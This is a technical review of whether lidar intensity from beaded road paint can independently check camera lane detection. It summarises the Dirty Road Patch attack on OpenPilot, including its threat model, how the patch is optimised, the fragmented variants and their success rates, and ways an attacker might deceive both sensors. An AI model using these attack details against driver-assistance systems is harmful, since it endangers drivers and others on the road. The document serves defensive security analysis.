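# Lidar intensity as independent evidence of painted lane markings

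## Road-surface attacks on cameras and the idea of checking them with lidar

Many modern cars can steer themselves within a lane, and most of them use a camera to find the painted lines. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, can also detect these lines because it records how strongly each pulse comes back, and road paint usually returns more laser light than asphalt does. Security researchers became interested in using lidar this way after they showed that material laid on a road can make a camera system misjudge the lane. If a lidar scans the same stretch and places the lines somewhere other than where the camera does, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the camera.

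### From camera image to steering angle

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. The driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design, in which the system detects the lane lines, calculates a steering angle, and turns the wheel. The paper's example is OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners add to an ordinary car by mounting a dashcam.

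Twenty times a second, OpenPilot crops the camera frame to the road ahead and feeds it to a neural network, together with a memory of the previous frame. In the versions that Sato and colleagues studied, the network gives positions for the left line, the right line and a likely driving path, at 192 points one metre apart. The software fits a smooth curve to each. In the simplest scheme the car then aims for the average of the two lines,

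$$\rho(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,l(d) + r(d)\,],$$

where $l(d)$ and $r(d)$ are the sideways positions of the left and right lines at distance $d$ ahead. OpenPilot also mixes in the network's own predicted path, weighted by confidence. A controller works out the steering angle that would follow the result.

No step in this chain tests whether a detected line is paint. Any error in the lines carries over to the path. If one detected line moves a metre sideways, the average of the two moves half a metre, and if both lines bend left, so does the path. A Toyota RAV4 in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane has only 0.735 metres to spare on each side, and in a 2.7-metre local lane only 0.285 metres.

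A lane-detection error in a single frame does almost no harm because OpenPilot limits how fast the steering angle can change. The angle can change by at most 1.25 degrees between frames, which at 45 mph shifts the car sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. An attacker therefore has to fool the lane detector over many consecutive frames, while the earlier errors move the car and change the camera's view of the road.

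### The Dirty Road Patch

In 2019, researchers at Tencent made a Tesla steer towards the adjacent lane by placing a few small white stickers on a road that had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues wanted an attack that works on properly marked roads, which manufacturers design lane centering for. They used a road-surface patch, which is printed or painted material laid on the road to make a camera system misjudge the lane.

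The attacker in their threat model has bought or rented the same car model, has full knowledge of its lane centering software, and has driven the target road once to record the camera's view of it. The victim drives at the speed limit with no vehicle close ahead. The attack succeeds if the car reaches the edge of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, which the authors take as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard.

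The patch imitates the adhesive sheets that road crews use to seal cracks. The attacker prints a grey pattern resembling dust and white stains on an asphalt-coloured base. To design the pattern, software pastes a draft patch into a top-down version of the recorded images, calculates how the car would steer, and shifts the later images to match the car's new position. It repeats this many times, adjusting the greys to bend the car's path as sharply as possible while keeping the pattern faint.

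Any lidar check depends a good deal on what happens to the real lane lines. Sato and colleagues describe "drawing the same lane lines as the original ones on the patch" wherever it would cover them, and they keep the dirt pattern darker than the lines. They admit that the attack would be easier without this rule, but they kept it because a patch that preserves the lane looks like legitimate road work, and road crews are less likely to remove it.

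The standard patch was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. That is wider than a highway lane, so a patch centred on the lane covers the paint on both sides. The camera instead sees copies of the lines, printed on the patch in the right places. The design specified how these copies should look to a camera and to a driver, but not how they should reflect a laser. A lidar might therefore register two correct lines, two faint ones or none, depending on what the attacker prints with.

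### How strong the evidence is

Most of the published success rates come from recorded drives with the patch added digitally. Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips of driving in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to steer the car both left and right in each. The faintest pattern succeeded in 97.5% of these 80 scenarios, and two more visible patterns succeeded in all of them. The car took about 0.9 seconds on average to reach the edge of the lane. In a survey of 100 drivers, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the attack took effect, even with the most visible pattern.

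The researchers also tried a cruder method on the same clips, drawing a solid white false line across the patch area. They tested the line in every possible position and kept the most successful one.

| Length of attacked area | Dirty Road Patch | False white line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100% | 53.8% |

Where real lines are present, a short false line barely affects the system. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) still rates a weakness to drawn lines as the more severe problem, because a line is much easier to put down. A false line in real road paint would probably appear bright in lidar data, whereas a grey stain pattern might not. Other attacks use stickers, shadows or projected light, and each has to be judged by its own material.

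A sheet 36 metres long is hard to lay unnoticed, so the group tried smaller pieces. In *WIP*, a workshop paper from February 2021, Sato, Shen and colleagues divided the area into fifteen pieces of 1.8 by 7.2 metres and used only those where the pattern matters most. With eight pieces, the attack still succeeded in 93.8% of the scenarios, with an average time of 1.28 seconds. With six, it succeeded in 76.3%. They estimated from product videos that each piece would take 5 to 10 seconds to lay. They did not test the pieces on a road, and these scenarios too used digital images.

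The eight-piece version would leave more of the original paint for a lidar to detect. If the grid is centred on a highway lane, ten of its fifteen cells lie over a lane line. Eight pieces cannot cover all ten, so at least two 7.2-metre stretches of paint stay exposed.

The only printed patch was a 1:12 scale paper model, which Sato and colleagues laid on a paper road and viewed with the real OpenPilot dashcam. The system's steering output was 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch and 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted from the design. The effect stayed between 20 and 25 degrees under twelve lighting conditions. This is good evidence that the pattern still works when it is printed and seen through a real camera. It is not evidence about lidar, because laser-printed paper is a poor stand-in for road paint or an adhesive patch.

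In a driving simulator, with a patch 70 metres long, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. (The main text implies 180 runs per road type, while an appendix lists 100.)

Sato and colleagues tested the attack on a real car by falsifying its lane detection output rather than laying a patch on the road. They installed OpenPilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph along a dead-end road, past cardboard boxes that stood just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs in which they replaced the lane detection network's output with a false sequence from the simulator, and in none of the ten normal runs. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated. The test shows what follows once lane detection has failed, but not that a patch on asphalt would cause the failure. The researchers acknowledge this gap and attribute it to safety and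 to their lack of access to a private test track.

OpenPilot has also changed since the December 2019 version behind the main results, which still used lane lines to stay in lane. In *Autonomy*, Schäfer, writing as head of the autonomy team at OpenPilot's developer comma.ai, says that the first models able to steer well without lane lines became an option in March 2021 and the default in July 2022. A network without explicit lane lines may still be misled by the road surface, but the old success rates do not necessarily apply to it.

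### The proposal to add lidar

Sato and colleagues first tried to stop the attack in software. They ran the camera images through five standard filters, such as compression, blurring and added noise, to try to disrupt the pattern. Strong filtering reduced the attack's success, but it also made the car leave its lane in normal driving. At settings that did not disrupt normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

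They then considered sources other than the camera. They wrote that lidar can pick up the "tiny laser reflection differences" of lane markings and so could detect lanes separately, but they did not test this. They objected to the price, typically $4,000 or more per sensor, which kept lidar out of ordinary cars with lane centering. They thought a detailed stored map of the lane lines was more feasible, but warned that it would sometimes disagree with the camera without an attack, for instance because the car had misjudged its own position. The workshop paper likewise lists maps and a detector for suspicious road patches as future work, but not lidar.

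That was the position in 2020 and 2021. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, has since cut the price of one car lidar to $200, according to KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong*. Its competitor RoboSense sold about 866,900 lidars for driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026 (RoboSense, 2026). The cost objection is now much weaker, so the technical question of whether lidar would provide good evidence deserves more attention.

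### What a lidar records

A lidar sends out short laser pulses, usually in the near infrared, just beyond the red end of visible light. The sensor stores each reflection it receives from the road, called a return, as a point with a position and an intensity (the strength of the reflection). Manufacturers scale intensity differently, so the same value from two sensors may represent different reflection strengths.

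As the sensor sweeps, each laser beam measures a row of points on the road, called a scan line. Where a scan line crosses a lane marking, a few of its points should be brighter than their neighbours. Software can recover the marking without any image by joining these bright spots from one scan line to the next.

Painted lane markings appear bright in lidar data largely because of retroreflection, the reflection of light back towards its source. Road paint contains glass beads that make markings shine in a driver's headlights, and the beads have a similar effect on a lidar's laser light.

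A camera, by contrast, mostly records daylight or lamplight scattered by the road, so the two sensors respond to different properties of the same surface. A grey that matches dirt in a photograph may be bright or dark in the near infrared, and there is no way to tell which from the photograph. This difference is a reasonable physical argument for using lidar as a check, but both sensors could still make the same mistakes.

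### When a second sensor helps

Here, two sensors are independent if whatever fools one does not also fool the other. The two safety functions in the Camry test were not independent in this way, because both took their lane lines from the same detection software. The researchers had overridden that software, so the lane departure warning, which should sound when the car drifts out of its lane, stayed silent in all ten attacked runs.

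The point can be put as a probability. Let $C$ be the event that the camera system detects a certain false line, and $L$ the event that the lidar system detects the same one. Then

$$P(C \text{ and } L) = P(C) \times P(L \mid C).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each system makes such an error once in a thousand cases. If the errors are unrelated, both occur together once in a million cases. If half of the things that deceive the camera also deceive the lidar, both occur together once in two thousand. Under attack, even that estimate is too optimistic, because the attacker chooses the material and will look for one that deceives both sensors. Low error rates in ordinary driving are therefore weak evidence about $P(L \mid C)$ under attack.

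Whether lidar intensity can serve as independent evidence comes down to three questions, which need different kinds of measurement.

Lidar may miss real lane markings that are worn, wet or covered in dirt. If this happens often, lidar readings will often conflict with correct camera detections, and a car that reacts to every such conflict will be unpleasant or even dangerous to drive.

The Dirty Road Patch hides the true lane markings and puts copies in their place, so a lidar check cannot rely on detecting the true markings. The lidar's reading depends instead on the reflectance of the material the attacker chose. Finding no line at all is a different warning from finding a line in another position.

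An attacker who knows about the lidar check could also deceive the lidar, either by making the false line from a material that appears bright to both sensors or by interfering with the laser measurement directly. If both sensors then detect the same false line, the car assigns higher confidence to the wrong lane than it would have with a camera alone.

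## Why beaded paint looks bright to a lidar, and how many points a line receives

Suppose a lidar on a car roof, 1.8 metres above a flat road, fires a pulse at dry asphalt 20 metres ahead. The asphalt absorbs much of the light and scatters the rest in all directions, and the sensor's lens collects only the tiny share that comes straight back. A painted line stands out if it sends back a clearly larger share and enough pulses land on it.

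### The return from plain asphalt

A diffuse surface scatters light so evenly that it looks equally bright from every direction. For such a surface, the lidar range equation gives the received power as

$$P_r = P_t\,\rho\cos\theta\,\frac{D^2}{4R^2}\,\eta_{sys}\,\eta_{atm}.$$

Here $P_t$ is the power of the outgoing pulse and $P_r$ the power that reaches the detector. The reflectance $\rho$ is the share of light that the surface reflects at the laser's wavelength, and $\theta$ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the road. $D$ is the diameter of the receiving lens and $R$ the distance to the road. The two $\eta$ factors are the fractions of light that pass through the sensor's optics and the air. *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes* (2025) uses an equivalent equation.

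The $R^2$ appears because a lens of fixed size catches a smaller share of the scattered light the further away it is. *Radiometric fingerprinting of object surfaces using mobile laser scanning* (Schwab and Kolbe, 2026) starts from a more general equation in which the received power falls as $1/R^4$. That falloff applies to targets smaller than the laser spot. A road is larger than the spot, so the lit area grows with $R^2$ and the received power falls only as $1/R^2$.

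The cosine matters more for roads than for most targets because the beam hits them at a shallow angle. On a flat road, $\cos\theta$ equals the sensor's height divided by $R$, so the return from asphalt falls roughly with the cube of distance. For the roof-mounted lidar, $\cos\theta$ is 0.18 at 10 metres and 0.045 at 40 metres. Combined with the $R^2$ term, this drop in the cosine makes the return at 40 metres about one sixtieth of the return at 10 metres.

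Schwab and Kolbe tested the cosine law in a laboratory with a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-beam lidar, and a target with four calibrated grey strips 2 metres from the sensor. The readings followed the cosine as they turned the target. Asphalt is rougher than a calibration target, and some of its stones have faces tilted towards the sensor, so its return probably falls less steeply than the equation predicts.

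### What a glass bead adds

Road crews drop glass beads onto fresh paint, where the beads sink partway in and stick. *Glass Beads*, a Texas Department of Transportation manual page, explains that the rounded top of each bead bends incoming light towards the part embedded in the paint. The white pigment there scatters the light, and some of it passes back through the bead, which bends it again into a narrow cone towards the source. The return is therefore much more concentrated than the scatter from asphalt. The beam's shallow angle also weakens it less, because a sphere has the same shape from every side.

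How narrow the cone is depends on the refractive index $n$, which measures how strongly the glass bends light. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Refractive Index of Glass Beads for Use in Road-marking Applications*, traced rays through a single bead. A ray that strikes the surface at angle $a$ continues inside at a smaller angle $b$, where $\sin a = n\sin b$. After one reflection at the back it leaves in the direction

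$$\theta_{out} = 180^\circ + 2a - 4b.$$

The ray returns exactly to its source when $a = 2b$. Rays close to the centre of the bead meet this condition when the index is 2. Shin and colleagues calculated that the return from the whole bead, for a detector 0.2 degrees away from the light source, is strongest at an index between 1.9 and 2.0. Their measurements on commercial beads mostly agreed.

Ordinary road beads are made from recycled window glass with a refractive index of 1.5. Light passing near the centre of such a bead would focus half a radius behind it, so it lands on the paint as a patch rather than a point. Shin and colleagues counted only mirror-like reflection at the back of the glass, which is weak in ordinary beads. Vedam and Stoudt calculated in *Retroreflection from spherical glass beads in highway pavement markings* that most of the light returned by real markings comes from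 diffuse reflection off the paint behind the bead.

*Glass Beads for Road Markings* (Wenzel, Burghardt and colleagues, 2022) lists values for common bead types that fit both accounts. The values are given as R_L, the standard measure of a marking's retroreflection under headlights, in millicandelas per square metre per lux.

| Bead type | Refractive index | Size (mm) | Typical R_L on black | Typical maximum R_L in white paint |
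|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.5 | 0.1–0.85 | under 100 | 300–350 |
| Large | 1.5 | 0.6–2.0 | under 100 | 350–400 |
| Premium | 1.6–1.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 300–400 | 850–1,000 |
| High-index | 1.9 | 0.2–1.0 | over 3,000 | over 1,800 |

Standard beads return little light without white paint behind them, but high-index beads work well even on a black background. The black-background figures do not come from an official test, and Burghardt works for a company that makes road-marking materials, but the difference between the beads is too large for either caveat to matter much.

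Beads also have to sit at the right depth in the paint. Vedam and Stoudt put the best depth for a refractive index of 1.50 at 59% of the bead's diameter. One reason is that light from a distant headlamp arrives almost horizontally and lands on the far side of the bead, no higher than about a tenth of the diameter above its middle. Paint that reaches about 60% of the way up the bead lies behind all of this light, and any more paint only covers glass through which light could enter. *Multi-Scale Quality Evaluation of Road Markings from Glass Bead Distribution* uses 50–60% as a reference, while Wenzel and colleagues cite earlier calculations of 70–85%. In practice, beads can sit too high or too low, and *Evaluating Mobile LiDAR Intensity Data for Inventorying Durable Tape Pavement Markings* lists air temperature, material temperature and bead size as causes.

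Traffic scratches the beads and eventually knocks some out. Wenzel and colleagues tumbled marked panels in a drum with corundum, a mineral harder than glass, and found that R_L fell as the beads became scratched, much faster for some beads than for others. Where a bead is missing, only the paint remains, and it reflects light diffusely. White paint without beads may still reflect more laser light than asphalt, but it lacks the extra return that beads give at shallow angles.

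### Headlights and lasers measure different things

Road authorities judge markings by R_L, but R_L may not predict lidar intensity because the two measurements use different geometry. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Measurement of Retroreflective Pavement Marking Materials* (2018) specifies a marking 30 metres away, a headlamp 0.65 metres above the road and a driver's eye at 1.2 metres. The light arrives 88.76 degrees from the vertical, and the lines from the marking to the lamp and to the eye are 1.05 degrees apart.

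R_L is the brightness seen by the driver divided by the light arriving at the marking, measured perpendicular to the beam. In this geometry, a perfectly white diffuse surface would have an R_L of only about 7. A good standard marking has an R_L of 300 or more, making it over forty times brighter, which is why unbeaded paint almost disappears at night.

A lidar's laser and detector are almost in the same place, and Velodyne's *VLP-32C User Manual* describes their separation as negligible. If they were 2 centimetres apart, the angle between the outgoing and returning light at 30 metres would be about 0.04 degrees, compared with 1.05 degrees for a driver. For this arrangement, *Coherent lidar for ride-hailing autonomous vehicles* (2025) says that the range equation should use the reflectance measured straight back along the beam, not the general diffuse value from a datasheet.

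A lidar therefore receives light from the centre of the cone, while a driver receives it from about a degree off centre. This should favour high-index beads. *Experimental Determination of Glass Bead Retroreflectivity for Aircraft Geometries* cites earlier literature suggesting that beads with an index of 1.9 give a higher peak return than 1.5 beads, but over a narrower range of angles. Two markings with the same R_L could therefore have different lidar intensities. R_L should still rank most dry markings roughly by lidar intensity. *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques* (Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues, 2025) found that R_L predicted how well markings stood out in lidar data on a dry or moist motorway.

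### Why water spoils the effect

A bead bends light because glass has a higher refractive index than air. Water has an index of about 1.33, so a submerged bead bends light much less. For a standard bead, the ratio of the bead's index to that of its surroundings drops from 1.5 in air to 1.13 in water, and the focus moves from half a radius behind the bead to more than three radii behind it. The returning light then spreads widely instead of forming a narrow cone. In *Effects of the Wet Retroreflectivity and Luminance of Pavement Markings*, Pike, Clear and colleagues (2019) describe how a marking under water sends much of the headlight's light away from the driver or camera at night.

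A higher refractive index compensates for this. A bead with an index of 1.9 has a ratio of 1.43 in water, nearly that of a standard bead in air, and Shin and colleagues cite experiments in which wet markings worked best with beads of index 2.4 or above. Large beads also help because their tops stick out of a thin film of water, but according to the Texas manual, they too become less effective as the water deepens.

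The water surface causes a separate loss because it reflects much of the light that hits it at a shallow angle. According to the standard reflection equations, a calm film reflects away about a third of the light from a lidar 1.8 metres above the road when the marking is 10 metres away, 57% at 20 metres and three quarters at 40 metres. Light returning from the marking loses a similar share as it leaves the water.

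Wet asphalt has the same mirror loss, so this loss alone would make both the line and the road fainter without making them harder to tell apart. Beyond some distance, the sensor would record neither. The beads' weaker focusing reduces the difference between paint and road. Real water films are also uneven and drain at different rates, so the size of the loss has to be measured in rain.

### Colour is a poor guide to laser reflectance

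A pigment can reflect very differently at a car lidar's wavelength, such as the Velodyne sensor's 903 nanometres, than in visible light (roughly 400 to 700 nanometres).

Jeong, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual‐Function Ceramic Pigments for Energy‐Efficient and Secure Autonomous Vehicles*, made car-paint pigments that stay cool in sunlight and reflect lidar pulses well. Their black pigment and an ordinary commercial black both reflect 5% of visible light, but in the near infrared theirs reflects 47% and the commercial black 4%. The commercial red in their comparison reflects less visible light than the commercial green (16% against 21%) but about twice as much near infrared (50% against 24%). The near-infrared figures are averages from 750 to 2,500 nanometres, so the values at one laser's wavelength may differ.

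Pigments of this kind are also relevant to road markings. US patent *US 12,391,836 B2* (2025) covers a method of marking a surface with a very black material that reflects at most 10% of visible light but at least 10% in the near infrared. The claim sets only these limits, so it does not establish how brightly such a mark would show on asphalt. The patent does confirm that someone has thought of markings for lidar that people can barely see.

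Visible colour may hardly matter with strong retroreflectors. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) reports negligible differences in how far glare spreads in lidar data from yellow, red, orange and white retroreflectors. The test did not cover the brightness of road paint, but its result fits the fact that yellow and orange pigments absorb mainly blue light, which a near-infrared laser does not emit.

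Lighting also affects the two sensors differently. A cast shadow changes the camera image but does not affect a lidar's own pulse. In an example scene from *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes*, the lidar intensity shows a white road line but not the shadows around it.

### What the intensity number means

A lidar does not normally report intensity in watts, and Kashani, Olsen and colleagues point out in *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* (2015) that the field lacks standard terms for correcting intensity.

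Many sensors store intensity as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. On the Velodyne VLP-32C, values from 0 to 100 represent diffuse surfaces that reflect 0 to 100% of the light, and 101 to 255 represent retroreflectors. *Calibrated Reflectivity*, from the lidar maker Ouster, describes a similar split, but with a logarithmic upper part. On that scale, 255 means a return 864 times stronger than one from a perfectly white diffuse target.

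The logarithmic part of the scale makes bright markings look more alike than they are. Between 100 and 255, the received strength doubles about every 16 steps. Suppose asphalt reads 10 and a marking reads 132. The marking's value is only 13 times as high, but its return is about 40 times as strong. If wear halves that return, the value falls only from 132 to about 116.

A large difference in R_L can come with a much smaller difference in lidar intensity. For *Effect of Road Marking Materials on LiDAR Response*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) drove a car with a 128-beam lidar 25 times along a dry test track in Austria. The lines on one side had standard beads, and those on the other had premium beads on textured paint. The premium lines had 3.7 times the R_L of the standard ones but only 1.56 times the lidar intensity. The different geometry of the two measurements may explain part of this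 gap, and the sensor's scale may explain some of the rest, since it runs from a black diffuse surface to an ideal reflector and does not give the actual strength of the return.

Very strong returns cause a different problem, saturation, in which the sensor's reading is already at its maximum and can't register a stronger reflection. In *Lidar for Maintenance of Pavement Reflective Markings and Retroreflective Signs*, Olsen, Parrish and colleagues (2018) used a lidar survey vehicle in Oregon to estimate retroreflection. Their estimates were accurate for road markings but not for road signs, which saturated the sensor. Saturation therefore seems to be less of a concern for lane markings than weak returns.

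### Correcting for distance, angle and beam

If software used one intensity threshold for the whole road, nearby asphalt could pass it while distant paint failed. Most methods therefore correct the readings first. For a diffuse surface, the range equation suggests multiplying the raw intensity $I$ by $R^2$ and dividing by $\cos\theta$:

$$I_{corrected} \propto \frac{I\,R^2}{\cos\theta}.$$

The inverse-square law fails at short range, so *Off-Road LiDAR Intensity Based Semantic Segmentation* (2024) uses only points between 6 and 60 metres away. Some sensors already correct for distance, so *Intensity-SLAM* (2021) applies only the angle correction. Correcting for distance twice would make everything far away look too bright. *Reflectivity Is All You Need!* (2024) has to convert between Velodyne and Ouster intensities, because Velodyne corrects for range and power inside the sensor while the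 Ouster data are uncorrected.

A manufacturer's correction may also work less well than advertised. Velodyne states that its calibrated values do not depend on distance. In Schwab and Kolbe's laboratory tests, the VLP-16 ranked four grey strips correctly up to 40 metres, but its readings were moderately consistent only within 15 metres, so a single bright point at 40 metres is weak evidence of paint.

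Individual beams in the same sensor can also give different intensity values for the same surface. Cheng, Patel and colleagues, in *LiDAR-based Lane Marking Extraction through Intensity Thresholding and Deep Learning Approaches*, corrected this without a reference target. They divided a stretch of road into small cells. For each value a beam recorded, they found all the cells where that beam had recorded it and averaged the other beams' values in those cells. They stored this average in a lookup table as the corrected value.

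The correction helped most on concrete, which is paler than asphalt and produces more false detections. Applying a threshold to the original values gave an F1 score of only 65.1% on concrete. This score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of markings found. The best method, a neural network trained on labels from the corrected data, reached about 85% on both surfaces.

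Software can avoid much of this by comparing a marking only with the road right next to it. The lidar contrast is

$$C = \frac{I_{marking} - I_{road}}{I_{road}}.$$

Neighbouring points have nearly the same distance and angle, so on a linear intensity scale any correction for these multiplies both intensities by nearly the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. This does not hold if the scale is logarithmic or if the points come from beams that respond differently.

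Contrast may improve with distance in dry weather, because the shallow angle weakens the return from asphalt more than the return from beads. The measurements by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. Between the nearest 15 metres and the band from 30 to 45 metres, median intensity fell by 36% for the standard markings and 13% for the premium markings. The cosine law alone would reduce a diffuse return by almost 80% between the midpoints of those bands. However, the researchers selected the marking points with an intensity threshold, which would have removed the faintest distant points and made the decline look smaller.

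### How many points land on a line

A line that reflects well still has to be hit. A typical roof-mounted lidar sweeps a fan of beams, one above the other, and each leaves its own scan line. A beam angled downwards by a small angle $\varphi$, in radians, hits the road at a distance $d \approx h/\varphi$, where $h$ is the sensor's height. If the next beam differs by an angle $a$, the gap between the two scan lines is approximately

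$$s \approx \frac{d^2 a}{h}.$$

Doubling the distance makes the gap between points along the road four times as large, while the spacing across the road only doubles. The table compares two vertical spacings, assuming a sensor height of 1.8 metres, a horizontal spacing of 0.2 degrees and a solid line 15 centimetres wide.

| Distance ahead | Gap between scan lines, 0.4° | Gap between scan lines, 0.1° | Points on the line per scan line | Points per metre of line, 0.4° | Points per metre of line, 0.1° |
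|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.39 m | 0.10 m | 4.3 | 11 | 44 |
| 20 m | 1.6 m | 0.39 m | 2.1 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 40 m | 6.2 m | 1.6 m | 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The number of points per metre of line falls with the cube of distance. At 40 metres, the coarser sensor puts about one point on every 6 metres. A finer vertical spacing gives four times as many scan lines, but no more points on each. Wider paint receives more points per scan line. The solid edge lines that Biermeier and colleagues studied on a German motorway were 30 centimetres wide, so they would receive twice as many points per scan line as the 15-centimetre dashed lines.

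Dashed lines are harder to detect. If a dash 6 metres long and 15 centimetres wide starts 10 metres ahead, the 0.4-degree sensor lays nine or ten scan lines across it, with about 30 points in total. At 20 metres, the dash receives three scan lines and five or six points. At 40 metres, it receives one scan line, or none in about one sweep in six. The 0.1-degree sensor would still put three or four points on the dash at 40 metres, enough to suggest a line but not to fix its direction precisely.

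Zhao and colleagues counted points on real dashes 6 metres long, 12 centimetres wide and 12 metres apart. Their sensor also stood 1.8 metres high. They do not report its horizontal spacing, so only the ratio between distance bands can be compared with the calculation. For evenly spaced beams, the formula gives 5.4 times as many points between 15 and 30 metres as between 30 and 45. The median counts were 43 and 9 for premium markings, a ratio of 4.8, and 33 and 6 for standard ones, a ratio of 5.5.

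The formula predicts many more points within 15 metres than beyond, but the medians in this nearest band were only 31 and 30. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this. One possible cause is that manufacturers often bunch the beams near the horizon, which produces fewer nearby points and more distant ones. Another is that there were only three dashes on each side, so the car may often have had little paint close to it.

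The size of the laser spot also affects how paint appears in the data. The beams in that sensor spread by 1.5 milliradians horizontally and 3.6 vertically. At 40 metres, the spot on the road would be about 6 centimetres wide but more than 3 metres long. A pulse aimed at the gap just before a dash can therefore partly hit the dash, and the beads may return enough light for the point to look like paint. This makes the sensor less likely to miss a dash but blurs where the dash begins and ends. At the sides of the line, a spot may cover both paint and asphalt and give an intermediate intensity.

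A moving car can gather more points by combining several sweeps. The lidar that Biermeier and colleagues used completes 20 sweeps a second. At 100 km/h, the car moves 1.4 metres between sweeps, so the scan lines take about a quarter of a second to cross the 6.2-metre gap at 40 metres. The software needs a precise estimate of how the car moved in that time, since an error would bend or smear the line. The delay also matters in a cross-check, because the Dirty Road Patch needed only about 0.9 seconds on average to bring a car to the edge of its lane.

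## Controlled tests of marking materials, dry and wet

Optical theory predicts that glass beads make a painted line bright to a lidar and that water undoes much of this effect. Several groups have tested this with markings they chose and weather they simulated. Most of them work for or with SWARCO, an Austrian producer of glass beads and marking systems, or 3M, which sells a rival marking tape. There is no sign that these ties distorted the sensor readings, but they did affect which markings the groups compared.

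### Eight markings in a wind tunnel

In *Visibility of various road markings for machine vision* (2021), Burghardt, Popp and colleagues tested eight materials in a climatic wind tunnel in Vienna, where they could control rain, fog and glare. The materials included white tape, orange paint, a greyish paint that imitated a severely worn line, and a structured marking, whose raised texture lets water drain off the beads. The structured marking consisted of cold plastic, a resin that hardens on the road, with premium beads of refractive index 1.6–1.7.

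SWARCO supplied the markings, and the headlight maker ZKW ran the measurements. SWARCO's *ZKW Group GmbH* describes a 905-nanometre lidar aimed at markings 16 metres away at an angle of 6.4 degrees, which corresponds to a sensor about 1.8 metres up, roughly at roof height. SWARCO's *High-Quality Road Markings Yield Higher Visibility for Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) reports ten lidars, but Harald Mosböck, a SWARCO vice president, mentions eight in Global Highways' *Ma(r)king the roads readable for self-driving cars* (2021), along with three cameras and 24 weather conditions.

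In dry conditions, both lidars and cameras detected the markings well. The structured marking with premium beads and the white tape gave the strongest signals, and the grey paint the weakest. Moisture reduced camera contrast by an average of 80% (69–86%) and lidar intensity by an average of 84% (72–96%).

The camera average compares the line with the road, while the lidar average describes only the line. If dry asphalt reads 10 on a linear scale and a dry line reads 100, the lidar contrast is 9. An 84% loss leaves the line at 16. If the asphalt still reads 10, the contrast falls to 0.6. If the asphalt has lost the same share, the contrast is still 9, and the main danger is that the sensor registers no return at all. The 84% figure therefore shows that wet lines are much fainter, but not how well they stand out from the road.

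Camera and lidar both perform worse in the same weather, which matters more for a cross-check. So if the lidar detects no line on a wet road, that is poor evidence that the camera's detection is false.

Glare hampers cameras, but SWARCO reports no significant effect on lidar detection. Much stronger light can still overwhelm a lidar. *LIBRE* (2020), a comparison of several lidars, used a 6-kilowatt xenon lamp to simulate the sun in a weather chamber. In the brightest part of the beam, the sensors recorded almost nothing from the road ahead. In fog, the white road markings and some reflectors remained partly visible at reduced intensity when most other surfaces had faded.

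In the wind tunnel study, dry orange paint returned far more light to the lidar than expected from its R_L. Mosböck attributes this to special pigmentation that works in the near infrared. R_L can therefore be a misleading guide to lidar intensity when the lines being compared have different colours.

### Premium beads on a dry road

The Austrian test-track study by Zhao and colleagues came closer to ordinary driving. The car followed another vehicle at 30–60 km/h, and its lidar worked at 950 nanometres. The lines were more than a year old, according to SWARCO's *LiDAR*. Premium lines had 3.7 times the R_L of standard ones but only 56% more lidar intensity.

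According to the same page, the premium lines gave twice the lidar intensity. The preprint by Zhao and colleagues supports that figure only at long range. The intensity advantage was 53% within 15 metres, 72% between 15 and 30 metres, and 98% between 30 and 45 metres.

The premium lines also yielded 14% more lidar points (a median of 80 against 70). The researchers had expected equal counts because both lines should have had a similar number and concentration of beads. The likely cause is the researchers' intensity threshold, which would discard more points from the fainter line. The two counts were almost equal within 15 metres and diverged further out, where returns are weaker.

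The premium line was brighter to the lidar but duller to a driver or camera, with a daytime visibility score of 141 against 192 for the standard line. This is modest but direct evidence that lidar and cameras respond to different properties of a marking.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the beads, because the premium line was also structured, while the standard line was flat.

Two other tests come closer to isolating the effect of the beads. SWARCO's *Better Visibility with High-Grade Reflective Glass Beads Also Supports LiDAR Systems* compares different beads on the same cold-spray plastic. The premium version gave readings 50–100% above the reference in every condition tested, including light rain and snowfall. These are first results from a company that sells the beads, and it gives no details of the sensor or the distances.

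In *LiDAR-based lane marking encoding using reflectivity variation*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled how beads were distributed over the surface of thermoplastic lines. In the laboratory, a surface distribution of 1.6–2.0% gave a stable, high-reflectivity signal that a lidar could distinguish, and the team used this to write a code into the line in units as short as 2 centimetres. Together, the two tests are good evidence that beads cause much of the brightness of a dry line.

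### Flat and structured lines under water

SWARCO's *Visible Road Markings for the Mobility of the Future* (2022) describes how SWARCO and ZKW compared two markings on a pedestrian crossing at St. Valentin, the Austrian proving ground where Zhao and colleagues also worked. Half of the crossing had a flat marking with standard beads, and the other half had a structured marking with premium beads. The team flooded the whole crossing several times at night and added glare from an oncoming vehicle.

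The lidars and cameras detected the structured half in every scenario, but the lidars sometimes failed to detect the flat half when it was wet, with or without glare. Burghardt, Chistov and colleagues published the journal version in 2023 as *Visibility of flat line and structured road markings for machine vision*.

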